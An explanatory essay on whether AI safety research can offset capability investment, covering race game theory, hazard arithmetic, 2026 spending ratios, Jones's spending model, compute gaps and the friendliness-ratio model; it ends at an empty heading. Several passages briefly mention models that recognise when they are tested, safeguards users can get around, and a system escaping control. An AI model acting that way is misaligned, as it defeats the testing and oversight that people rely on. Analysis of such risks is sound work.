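# Whether safety research can offset investment in dangerous AI, and how the number of developers affects risk

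## What do unfriendly AI, safety research and offsetting mean?

Companies, governments and charitable donors pay for two kinds of work on artificial intelligence (AI). Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, such as write longer programs or act for days without supervision. Safety research aims to make those systems less likely to cause serious harm. A company that trains some of the world's most powerful models often also employs a team to study how such models go wrong. A donor who grew rich on that company's shares may give part of the money to outside safety researchers.

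It is unclear whether the safety work in such cases offsets the capability work, meaning that it lowers risk by at least as much as the capability work raises it. The term is also used for the carbon credits that airline passengers buy, but the comparison is loose because AI risk has no equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide, which causes the same warming whoever emits it. Whether safety work is an offset also depends on how many organisations build advanced AI, because developers react to one another and safety money spent at one company may do little to reduce the risk from another.

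### Friendly and unfriendly AI

The older vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the design features that a benevolent or "Friendly" AI would need. His later chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) used "Friendly AI" both for the knowledge of how to build a powerful AI with a chosen aim and for an AI built with that knowledge. Unfriendly AI is very capable AI whose goals conflict with human interests, whether or not anyone meant it to be harmful.

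Yudkowsky treats an AI as an optimization process, meaning a system that steers the world into a small set of outcomes (its target) out of a vast number of possibilities. Natural selection is another such process, and it shapes animals without loving or hating them. A powerful system can therefore endanger people without malice, simply because its target leaves them out. In a blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky calls unfriendly AI the default result when researchers with shallow insight build a system that goes on to improve itself.

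Yudkowsky describes two ways that the builders of an AI can fail. In technical failure, the system does not work as its builders think it does. His example is a probably apocryphal story about a neural network that the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. It sorted the researchers' own photographs perfectly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. In philosophical failure, the builders aim at the wrong thing. Someone might program an AI to put a favourite political system into effect, believing that it will make people happier. The AI's goal is then the political system rather than people's happiness, so it will carry on with the system even after learning that it makes people miserable. Yudkowsky points out that the first communists were mostly idealists, and that people who cause huge catastrophes need not be evil. A developer's good intentions are therefore weak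 evidence that money given to that developer is harmless.

These arguments were made from first principles, when there was no AI to test them on, but relevant behaviour can now be observed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical problem for safety testing. One example is a model that recognises when it is being tested. This falls well short of the catastrophe Yudkowsky had in mind, but it makes such a catastrophe harder to rule out.

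Researchers have since mostly dropped "friendly" and "unfriendly". According to an online discussion, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, MIRI still used "Friendly AI" in its drafts on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. It is unclear who coined the new term. Another thread, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traces it to a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but a contributor to the first discussion asked Russell, who denied coining it. Today most researchers would call an unfriendly AI "misaligned" and describe the danger as loss of control.

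The new terms do not mean quite the same thing as the old ones. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay in the newsletter The Real AI, separates intent alignment (the AI behaves as intended) from value alignment (the AI acts in accordance with a person's values). An AI that helps a poisoner is aligned with its user's intent but not friendly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert assessment, accordingly classifies cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction.

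The meaning of "safety" has also broadened. The companion essay, *Alignment and safety, part one*, says that people worried about human extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015, partly to gain legitimacy by including problems such as self-driving car crashes. Some of them later promoted the narrower term "existential safety" because the broad one had become too diluted. A company's safety budget can therefore cover almost anything from rude chatbots to extinction, so it is hard to tell from its size alone which risk it reduces.

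### What "investing in unfriendly AI" can mean

Building unfriendly AI most plainly means building a harmful system on purpose. Apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes already exist, and an AI agent written to break into hospital networks would be another example. Casper and Mindermann report a steep rise in misuse incidents, with cyberattacks and sexual abuse material prominent among them. People who build such systems seldom fund safety research, so the question of offsetting rarely arises for them, but the damage they do is one of the problems that everyone else's safety work has to address.

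A developer can also build capable systems without adequate safeguards while meaning no harm. Most of the debate about offsetting concerns this case, which is hard because "adequate" is a matter of judgement, though some instances are fairly clear. Casper and Mindermann note that AI now outperforms PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biochemical abilities that can be misused, and that developers distribute these abilities with safeguards that users can consistently get around.

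People can also hold a financial stake in a developer, such as shares, a loan, or an employee's stock options. They can do this without writing code or having a say in what the company builds. How responsible the stake makes them depends on whether the money changes what the developer does. Buying newly issued shares gives the company cash to spend on computers, whereas buying existing shares from another investor helps fund the company only indirectly, if at all, by supporting the share price.

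### Capability research, safety research and differential progress

Casper and Mindermann sort safety research into four areas. Risk assessment means testing what a model can and will do. Developing trustworthy systems includes methods such as filtering dangerous material out of training data. Control means monitoring a system in use and being able to intervene. The 2026 edition makes societal resilience a separate area, on the ground that prevention alone has proved insufficient. When an attack gets through, somebody has to patch the software or treat the patients.

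The stated aim of the Singapore meeting was investment that would let safety research keep pace with capabilities. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, had already argued for a more ambitious goal, differential intellectual progress, defined as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". Applied to AI, this means safety work should *outpace* capability work, so that people know how to build safe superhuman AI before they can build any other kind.

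The case for it is that a friendly AI requires both the capability and the knowledge of how to make AI friendly, while an unfriendly one requires only the capability. Suppose, for illustration, that at today's pace the capability is ten years away and the safety knowledge twelve. Unfriendly AI would then become possible two years before friendly AI. Doubling the pace of both kinds of research would shorten the times to five years and six, so unfriendly AI would still be possible first, by one year. Doubling the pace of safety research alone would produce the safety knowledge in six years, four years before the capability. On this view, a donor should care less about the total amount of research than about which kind gets ahead. The approach is also practical, since a donor acting alone can speed up safety research, whereas slowing capability research takes the agreement of many.

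However, a single project can be both kinds of research. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could already translate and answer questions, but it had learned only to continue a text. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes how a user who wanted a translation had to begin a list of paired English and French fruit names and leave the last pair unfinished. Alignment techniques taught the model to follow instructions. That was progress on a real safety problem, getting a system to do what its user wants, and it also turned an awkward research model into a product that anyone could use. Research on AI agents, which can operate other software as well as converse, can have the same two effects. Casper and Mindermann observe that doubts about agents' reliability are holding back adoption, so progress on reliability encourages the industry's growth as well as making agents safer.

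It can be unclear whether even non-technical work raises or lowers the risk from AI. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, Tomasik considers better forecasting methods, which might help governments react sensibly to AI, but asks whether a single government that had them would use them to speed up an arms race. An estimate of an offset therefore can't just classify each project as safety or capability research. It needs some measure of how much of each the project produces, such as the leakage ratio, the amount of capability research produced per unit of safety research.

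### How one developer's care depends on another's

Tomasik also describes how a race pressures a team to produce something that can win, even if the result is much worse than the team would ideally want. Game theory formalizes this with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice.

In a simple example, two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100. Each can be careful or hasty. If they choose alike, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one is hasty, the hasty one finishes first four times in five. The winner's system is safe if the winner was careful, but if the winner was hasty, it causes a catastrophe one time in five, and neither developer gets the prize.

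| Choices | A's expected prize | B's expected prize | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 | 50 | 0% |
| A hasty, B careful | 64 | 20 | 16% |
| A careful, B hasty | 20 | 64 | 16% |
| Both hasty | 40 | 40 | 20% |

If both developers are careful, A gains by turning hasty, because its expected prize rises from 50 to 64. B's falls to 20, so B does better by turning hasty too, and both end at 40. Neither then gains by going back to being careful alone, since its expected prize would drop to 20. Mutual haste is the only Nash equilibrium of this game, although both developers would prefer mutual care. If a donor persuaded A to be careful while B stayed hasty, A's expected prize would halve and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 20 to 16 percent.

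The result depends on how the developers value disaster. In the table, a catastrophe means only that the prize is lost. If each developer counts it as a further loss of 200, turning hasty against a careful rival yields 32, which is less than staying careful yields, so mutual care also becomes an equilibrium. Mutual haste remains an equilibrium because it yields 0, while being careful alone yields minus 12. Which equilibrium the developers reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Race models extend this reasoning to more developers and to finer choices between speed and care.

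### Hazard, and the two conditions for an offset

The table treats catastrophe as a single draw. In reality the danger lasts for months or years, and the usual tool for that is hazard: the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. If H is the hazard added up over a period, the probability P of a catastrophe within the period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is the constant 2.718. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and P of about 11 percent. Simply adding the monthly figures would give 12 percent, which is slightly too high because the later months matter only if the world has got through the earlier ones. The difference grows with time. Ten years at the same hazard give H = 1.2 and a probability of about 70 percent, where plain addition would give an impossible 120.

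Hazards from separate sources add up within H, which makes H the natural place to do the accounts. Suppose a new capability project raises the hazard from 1 to 1.5 percent a month for a year. H goes from 0.12 to 0.18, and the probability of catastrophe from about 11 to about 16 percent. To offset the project, safety work has to take 0.06 back out of H. (These figures are invented. Nobody has measured the real hazard.)

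The safety work must reduce the same risk that the project raised. For example, releasing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, raises the risk of misuse if the model is good at designing pathogens. If the developer then pays for research on catching models that deceive their testers, that research may lower the risk of losing control of some future system, but it does nothing to stop someone from misusing a downloaded copy. For that danger, Casper and Mindermann recommend other measures, including filtering the training data and screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA. Hazards add, so a donor who cares only about the total chance of catastrophe could count a reduction in one hazard against an increase in another. But the donor would need to estimate both on a common scale, and overestimating the reduction or underestimating the increase by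 a factor of ten would turn an apparent offset into a large net harm.

Safety work must also arrive in time. If the work in the example cuts the hazard by half a percentage point a month but takes effect only after six months, it has removed 0.03 by the end of the year, half of what it needed to, and the probability of catastrophe is about 14 percent. It could make up the rest by continuing to cut the remaining hazard for six months after the project's contribution has ended. It can't catch up if the danger is concentrated in one moment, as when a single system first becomes able to escape control. Yudkowsky feared that kind of case, and thought it more likely that the problem of friendly AI is solvable but nobody will get around to solving it in time than that it is impossible.

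For some risks, we can already tell roughly how long safety research has. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. Safeguards on a company's own servers therefore provide roughly that much time before people can download a comparable model, and no one can recall a model after its release. Publishing a safety method in that time is not enough, because developers also have to adopt it. According to Casper and Mindermann, many recent AI incidents could have been prevented with methods that already existed.

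## Who builds frontier AI, and what do they spend on capabilities and on safety?

Computing power is probably the largest cost of building advanced AI, so the accounts of the companies that buy it are a good guide to how much goes into capabilities. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the forecasts that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have given investors and gets $720–740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 (spending on long-lived assets, mainly data centres and the chips inside them). Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the year's total at nearly three times the 2024 level. The growth may well continue, as Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion for scaling AI over the next five years.

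These totals overstate research spending because they include Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud servers, and chips used only to answer customers' questions. The accounts of a single developer give a better estimate. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had to publish its finances when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to Sacra, a research firm that serves investors, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. That figure still includes the cost of running existing models as well as training new ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, several times the $141 billion it has raised. He reads its core business plan as using AI to improve AI, which Anthropic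 says it must achieve or lose to its rivals.

Spending on research staff is harder to find. Sacra reports Anthropic's third-quarter operating result with and without both share-based pay and about $2 billion in charges for matching donations. The difference implies that share-based pay for all staff, including researchers, was at most about $1 billion. That excludes cash salaries, but computing cost $9.9 billion in the same quarter.

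### Who pays for safety

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026), a member of its AI staff, expects it to direct about $1 billion in AI grants that year from its main partner, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Other funders, the largest of which are Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation, would bring the year's total to about $1.8 billion, based on their plans and recent rates of giving. This total counts some money twice, because funders also give to one another.

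Coefficient's public list of AI safety grants for 2025 comes to about $400 million, so its giving may have risen two and a half times in a year, or somewhat less, since the list leaves out private grants. The four technology companies' capital spending rose by 84 percent in the year to the third quarter. But chips also improve, so each dollar buys more computing power. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Safety grants may therefore be growing faster than capability spending but more slowly than the stock of computing power.

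Governments appear to spend much less. In 2023, Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million safety programme for 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. Nobody seems to have compiled a worldwide total for 2026, but a few hundred million dollars is a reasonable guess.

The biggest gap in the figures is the companies' own spending, since frontier developers do not generally publish a safety budget. An alternative is to count the people working on safety. In the comments on lukeprog's post, Marcus Abramovitch extrapolates from earlier counts to estimate that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety worldwide. A Coefficient grantmaker replies that this is probably too low, because those counts leave out company staff and academics whose work is relevant.

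Head count is also becoming a worse measure of research. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports Anthropic's own estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's measured model research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, though people still set the tasks and supervised the work. When AI does that much of the work, the number of researchers matters less than the computing power they can use, and safety teams may have a smaller share of the computing power than of the staff.

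### One ratio, four answers

The ratio of capability spending to safety spending depends heavily on how each is defined. A rough calculation for 2026, based partly on assumed inputs, shows how much the ratio varies with the definitions.

Defined narrowly, safety means work aimed at catastrophic risks. Spending on it includes the philanthropies' $1.8 billion and the cost of the companies' own researchers. If half of Abramovitch's 1,400 people work at companies, and each costs $1 million in pay and overheads, that adds $0.7 billion, for a total of $2.5 billion.

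On a broad definition, safety also includes computing power for tests, filters that block harmful answers, monitoring of customers for misuse, and security. Anthropic's computing bill will be about $29 billion for the year if the fourth quarter matches the third, so three developers of that size would spend about $87 billion. If 5 percent of that went to these broader safety measures, they would cost about $4.3 billion. Adding this and $0.2 billion from governments would bring the broad total to $7 billion.

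| What counts as capability spending | Narrow safety ($2.5 billion) | Broad safety ($7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capital expenditure ($730 billion) | about 290 to 1 | about 100 to 1 |
| Three developers' computing bills ($87 billion) | about 35 to 1 | about 12 to 1 |

The ratio for the same year can be 290 or 12, and the choice of capability figure affects it more than the choice of safety figure. The second row is the fairer comparison for spending on making models more capable, though it still includes the cost of serving customers. The first row suits someone who thinks the whole build-out drives the race by making AI profitable.

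If we count papers instead, other AI research outnumbers safety research by about 50 to 1. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that safety made up about 2 percent of AI research articles between 2017 and 2022. That figure probably overstates safety's share of research today, because leading companies have commercial reasons to keep capability methods secret and few reasons to hide safety results, and because a short theoretical paper counts as much as an experiment on thousands of chips.

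These ratios don't show whether safety research offsets the risk from capabilities spending. A hundred dollars spent on data centres might add less risk than one dollar of safety research removes, or far more. Still, every ratio shows much less spending on safety than on capabilities, which raises the question of how much safety spending would be worthwhile.

### What would be worth spending?

The most developed answer comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). The paper starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) by limiting their economic activity to avoid it. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI is at least as large.

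US agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding which safety rules are worthwhile. The figure is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death values a life at $10 million. By the same logic, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the $85,000 the US economy produces per person each year. If the danger comes sometime in the next 10 to 20 years, avoiding it could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income every year.

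That would be the value of removing the risk completely. Since money may remove only some of it, Jones brings in effectiveness:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of GDP that it is best to spend on reducing the risk, and δ is the probability of catastrophe. V is the value of a person's remaining life, counted in years of consumption. At $10 million a life and $56,000 of consumption a year, V is about 180. The last term, η, is an elasticity: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones thinks it plausible that η is at least 0.01, so that 1 percent more money would cut a risk of 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. Multiplying gives

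0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

or about 1.8 percent of GDP. For the United States this is roughly $500 billion a year, some 70 times the broad worldwide estimate of safety spending above and 200 times the narrow one.

Jones then builds a fuller model, in which effectiveness changes with the amount spent. The baseline case assumes a single 1 percent risk of extinction, ten years away. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. In the model, a reduction of a third of a percentage point justifies this much spending because, at $10 million a life, Americans' remaining lives are worth more than a hundred times what the country produces in a year.

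| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The table makes the result look more robust than it is, because it changes only one assumption at a time, and by modest amounts. Jones also shows that the best amount to spend is zero when the product of three numbers is below 1, because even the first dollar then costs more than it is worth. The three numbers are the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5 in the baseline), the number of years available for spending (10), and what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP).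 The baseline product is 3. It would fall to 0.6 if spending were five times less effective or if the removable share of the risk were five times smaller, and to 0.3 if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

To allow for uncertainty about all the inputs, Jones drew 10 million random combinations of them. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the draws, but zero in a third of them. When he let the risk range up to 10 percent instead of 2 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

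Of Jones's inputs, the value of a life is the best grounded, and halving it still leaves a very large budget. Jones is cautious about the size of the risk, citing a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. He also leaves future generations out of the baseline. The weakest input is the effectiveness of safety spending. Nobody has measured how much a year's GDP, or even a billion dollars, would change the risk of extinction, and Jones's figures are his own judgements. A margin of three is thin when the effectiveness figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Jones makes a strong case for what safety would be worth if money could buy it, but he doesn't show that it can. His model also has one decision-maker choosing for everybody and takes the development of AI as given, so it leaves out rivalry between developers.

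The field could not absorb such sums soon in any case. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, JulianHazell (2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. According to lukeprog, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the next several years, but a shortage of people to vet and create projects is holding most of it back. He expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Even at $100 million each, giving away $500 billion a year would take about 5,000 grantmakers.

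The blogger Scott Alexander questioned whether grantmakers are the constraint, telling lukeprog that he could name five organisations able to make good use of an extra $10 million each. Lukeprog replied that a good group might still have a funding gap because it wanted money from other funders, its next project fell below Coefficient's standard for funding, or nobody had had time to look at it again. Both could be right, since $50 million is small compared with the sums waiting to be spent. For Jones's purposes, the dispute suggests that the effect of extra money depends on how quickly the field can find people to use it. A government that wanted to spend more could also buy things that need fewer specialists, such as computing power for safety researchers.

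### Who is at the frontier, and how far behind is everyone else?

Benaich calls the frontier "a three-lab race between Anthropic, OpenAI, and Google". Which lab leads depends on the measure. In October 2026, Anthropic led an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Google led the Arena ranking, which is based on the answers people prefer.

Other counts are higher. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) places China at the frontier too, based on recent open-weight models such as Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, a document on how they will manage the risks of more capable models. That figure is closer to the number of companies that expect to be near the frontier than to the number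 already there.

Many of the strongest developers behind the frontier release their models' weights, so the lag of open-weight models also shows roughly how far behind these developers are. Casper and Mindermann's estimate of 3 to 12 months fits at least one well-known case. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that Benaich credits with surpassing o1.

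Estimates of how many months open-weight models lag behind the leading ones can be too low or too high. They usually compare public release dates, but the leading companies have stronger models in-house before they release them, so the true lag is longer. Estimates can be too high if they test open-weight models with poor tools, because skilled users can get better results from the same model after its release. Benaich describes a controlled study of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, on 100 programming tasks, in which changing the tools, context and feedback available to the model raised its success rate from 52.5 to 65.5 percent, with no change to the model itself.

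### Computing power in the United States and China

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders with far less computing power. The size of the computing gap is uncertain, and estimates vary widely by measure.

Cottier and Bye (2026), writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, compare single sites in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They consider the Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, which belongs to China's leading AI chip designer, Huawei, one of the country's largest AI data centres. They measured the rooftop cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the computers inside could use, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips fill the buildings. They put Horinger's computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents (multiples of the output of Nvidia's H100 chip), with a 90 percent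 interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The gap may already be wider. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, updated two weeks after that comparison, lists 1,475,000 H100-equivalents at the site, which would put Horinger at between 5 and 6 percent. Horinger is unlikely to catch up soon, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there in early 2028.

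*Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a site with only Chinese chips that Z.ai had finished building and partly switched on by July. Horinger's computers run on 170 megawatts, about a sixth of the Z.ai site's 1 gigawatt. If chips like Horinger's filled all of Z.ai's site, it would hold up to 480,000 H100-equivalents, a third as many as Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and Z.ai's was not one of them. Both accounts can be right if Z.ai had switched on only a small part of its site, but James's report may also be exaggerated.

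The gap between chipmakers is larger. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. The main constraint for now is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period, so the gap in computing power may not narrow with the gap in memory.

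The gap between the United States and China is smallest when measured by electricity. Everlyn and colleagues put US data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and China's at over 24, a ratio of a little over 2 to 1. But these figures include data centres that do no AI work, and they don't account for how much computing each watt provides. Capacity is also hard to measure, and published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

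These figures measure each country's stock of AI chips only indirectly. Nvidia sells worldwide, and Chinese companies also use foreign chips bought before export controls tightened, smuggled in or rented abroad. The American lead in AI computing power is probably well above the 2 to 1 estimate based on electricity and below the 25 to 1 ratio between the two chipmakers.

### Why a count of projects says little

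Before large language models dominated the field, researchers tried to list every project trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think across many domains. Seth Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017) found 45 projects in 30 countries. Most were small or medium-sized projects in companies or universities, and most were not active on AGI safety. When Baum and two colleagues updated the survey in 2020, they found 72 projects in 37 countries.

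The figure of 72 overstates the number of serious competitors, because the surveys selected projects by their aim, whatever their size. A university group with a handful of researchers counted the same as DeepMind. The surveys were also a poor guide to which developers would matter later. The three largest projects in Baum's 2017 survey were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European neuroscience programme that has since ended without producing a frontier AI system. Anthropic appears in neither survey because it was not founded until 2021.

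A better measure gives each project a weight according to its size. Economists who study concentration take each firm's share of an industry, square the shares, add them up and divide 1 by the total. The result is the "effective number" of firms:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If 72 projects had equal shares of the world's computing power, the effective number of projects would be 72. In a hypothetical case where three of them had 30 percent each and the other 69 split the remaining 10 percent, it would be 3.7. Adding fifty small laboratories would barely change that figure.

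Even a weighted count can fail to show who is able to reach the frontier, because developers don't need to own the computers they use. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX's AI business owns the chips at Colossus 2 and shares them with Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection. Anthropic is one of Benaich's three leaders, but SpaceX is not, even though Colossus 2 is the world's largest AI data centre. A newcomer with enough money could in principle rent the computing power it needs to reach the frontier, and an established developer could fall behind if the owner of its data centre or its chip supplier refused to serve it.

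Whom to count also depends on the danger. The relevant count for the pressure to cut corners in a race is the number of developers close enough to the lead to win, perhaps three to a dozen today. Anyone able to download and run an open-weight model could misuse it, so the count for that danger has no obvious upper limit.

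## How much safety research would offset a given amount of capability research?

Gooen and Shovelain (2015), in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, compare safety and capability work in units of research instead of dollars. ("FAI" stands for friendly AI.) They don't define a unit precisely, but it is roughly the progress in a typical paper. They suppose that the world still needs G units of capability research before anyone can build AGI, and F units of safety research before anyone knows how to make it friendly. In their model, the AI will be friendly if the world finishes the safety research first, and unfriendly if it finishes the capability research first.

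### The friendliness ratio and the leakage ratio

The friendliness ratio is F, the amount of safety research that remains to be done, divided by G, the amount of capability research that remains. If 2,000 units of safety research and 20 units of capability research remain, the ratio is 100, so the world has to produce more than 100 units of safety research for every unit of capability research. If a laboratory then publishes work that contains 20 units of safety research and 1 unit of capability research, 1,980 and 19 units remain. The ratio rises to about 104, so everyone else now has to produce more safety research per unit of capability research than before.

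In general, a project that yields *a* units of safety research and *b* units of capability research lowers the ratio when

(F − a) / (G − b) < F / G, which simplifies to a / b > F / G

Gooen and Shovelain also express the same rule as a limit on a project's leakage ratio, b / a, which must be below G / F. With F = 2,000 and G = 200, the limit is 0.1. Of their three imaginary projects, a simulation of a rat fails with a ratio of 0.17, while a mathematics paper at 0.09 and some technical advocacy at 0.07 both pass.

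### How much safety research the world needs each year

Their second model adds time. If the world produces *f* units of safety research and *g* units of capability research a year, it finishes the first in F / f years and the second in G / g years. Safety comes first if F / f is smaller than G / g, or

f > (F / G) × g

Total yearly safety output must therefore exceed total yearly capability output multiplied by the friendliness ratio. Gooen and Shovelain apply this to a "venture", a group of organisations that takes responsibility for getting friendly AI built. The venture can't control outsiders, so it has to make up for what they do as well as for its own leaks.

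Suppose F = 2,000 and G = 200, as before, and outsiders produce 5 units of safety research and 20 units of capability research a year. The venture's safety output plus 5 must then exceed ten times the sum of 20 and its own leaks. Even if it leaks nothing, it must produce more than 195 units of safety research a year.

| Venture's yearly safety output | Most capability research it can leak a year | Highest leakage ratio |
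|---|---|---|
| 195 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 | 5.5 | 0.022 |
| 400 | 20.5 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 80.5 | 0.081 |

A slow venture must have almost no leaks, while a fast one can have more. Starting late makes the task even harder. If the venture starts five years late, outsiders will have used up half of G but hardly any of F, which raises the friendliness ratio from 10 to nearly 20 and the venture's minimum output from 195 units a year to 390.

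Research counts as a leak only if it reaches whoever eventually builds AGI. Gooen and Shovelain suggest that safety organisations could therefore share sensitive findings among themselves, and that they could start with projects that need no secrecy.

### A more lenient test for a single project

The friendliness ratio is a sensible target for the world as a whole, but it can mislead as a test of one project. Gooen and Shovelain do not make the following calculation, which uses their own quantities. A one-off project brings the completion of safety research nearer by a / f years and the completion of capability research nearer by b / g years. It narrows the gap between them when

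a / b > f / g

The project's ratio of safety to capability research has to exceed the world's current output ratio, which may be far below F / G. If F = 2,000, G = 200, and the world produces 10 units of safety research and 20 units of capability research a year, the friendliness ratio is 10 but the current output ratio is only 0.5. A project that yields 6 units of safety research and 1 unit of capability research has a ratio of 6, which is below the friendliness ratio but well above the current output ratio. It brings safety 0.6 years nearer (about seven months) and danger 0.05 years nearer (less than three weeks).

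At those rates, safety is 200 years away and danger is 10 years away, so shortening the 190-year gap by half a year would save nobody. The project can only matter if safety and danger turn out to be close to the same distance away, which could happen in two ways.

One possibility is that safety is much easier than people thought. If F is 100 rather than 2,000, safety is also 10 years away at the present rate, and the half-year the project gains might decide the outcome. The other possibility is that F is 2,000 but the world raises its safety output to 200 units a year. Safety is again 10 years away, but the project's 6 units bring it only 0.03 years nearer. The project does harm in this case because it brings the danger 0.05 years nearer.

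The two tests agree when the race is close, because f / g is then about equal to F / G. Someone who thinks friendly AI needs ten times as much research as unfriendly AI, but still hopes for a good outcome, must be counting on a huge expansion of safety research and should use the strict test. The lenient test suits someone who thinks the present mix of research might be nearly enough.

Almost any AI company with a decent safety team could claim to pass the lenient test. Capability spending in 2026 was between 12 and 290 times safety spending, depending on the definitions. If research output were proportional to spending, a project could produce eleven units of capability research for each unit of safety research and still lower the overall ratio of capability to safety research. Both tests assume that other developers don't react, but a rival might respond to another developer's safety work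 by taking more risks.

### Research is not a stock of points

One commenter on the post compared the model to a video game in which players collect research points, and said that real progress depends on particular insights, some of which may advance both safety and capabilities. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure F and G, and suggested that the mathematics was decorative if nobody could. A defender replied that people say the same about the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several unknown factors. That equation is useful mainly because it made people ask about factors they had not considered.

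The model shows that a project can be mostly safety research and still do harm, which is easy to miss without the algebra. But F and G are still guesses, so a laboratory can't use the model to determine whether its next paper is such a case.

The assumption that the first finished body of research decides everything may be a bigger problem. It fits a world in which AGI appears suddenly and there is no time to correct it. If people have years to work with increasingly capable systems, they can do much of the safety research after the capability arrives, as acknowledged in the discussion under the post. Developers today train a model, look for faults, fix some of them and start on the next model. There may then be no single F, and the important quantity is the safety work each generation needs before its release.

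### Can money buy back lost time?

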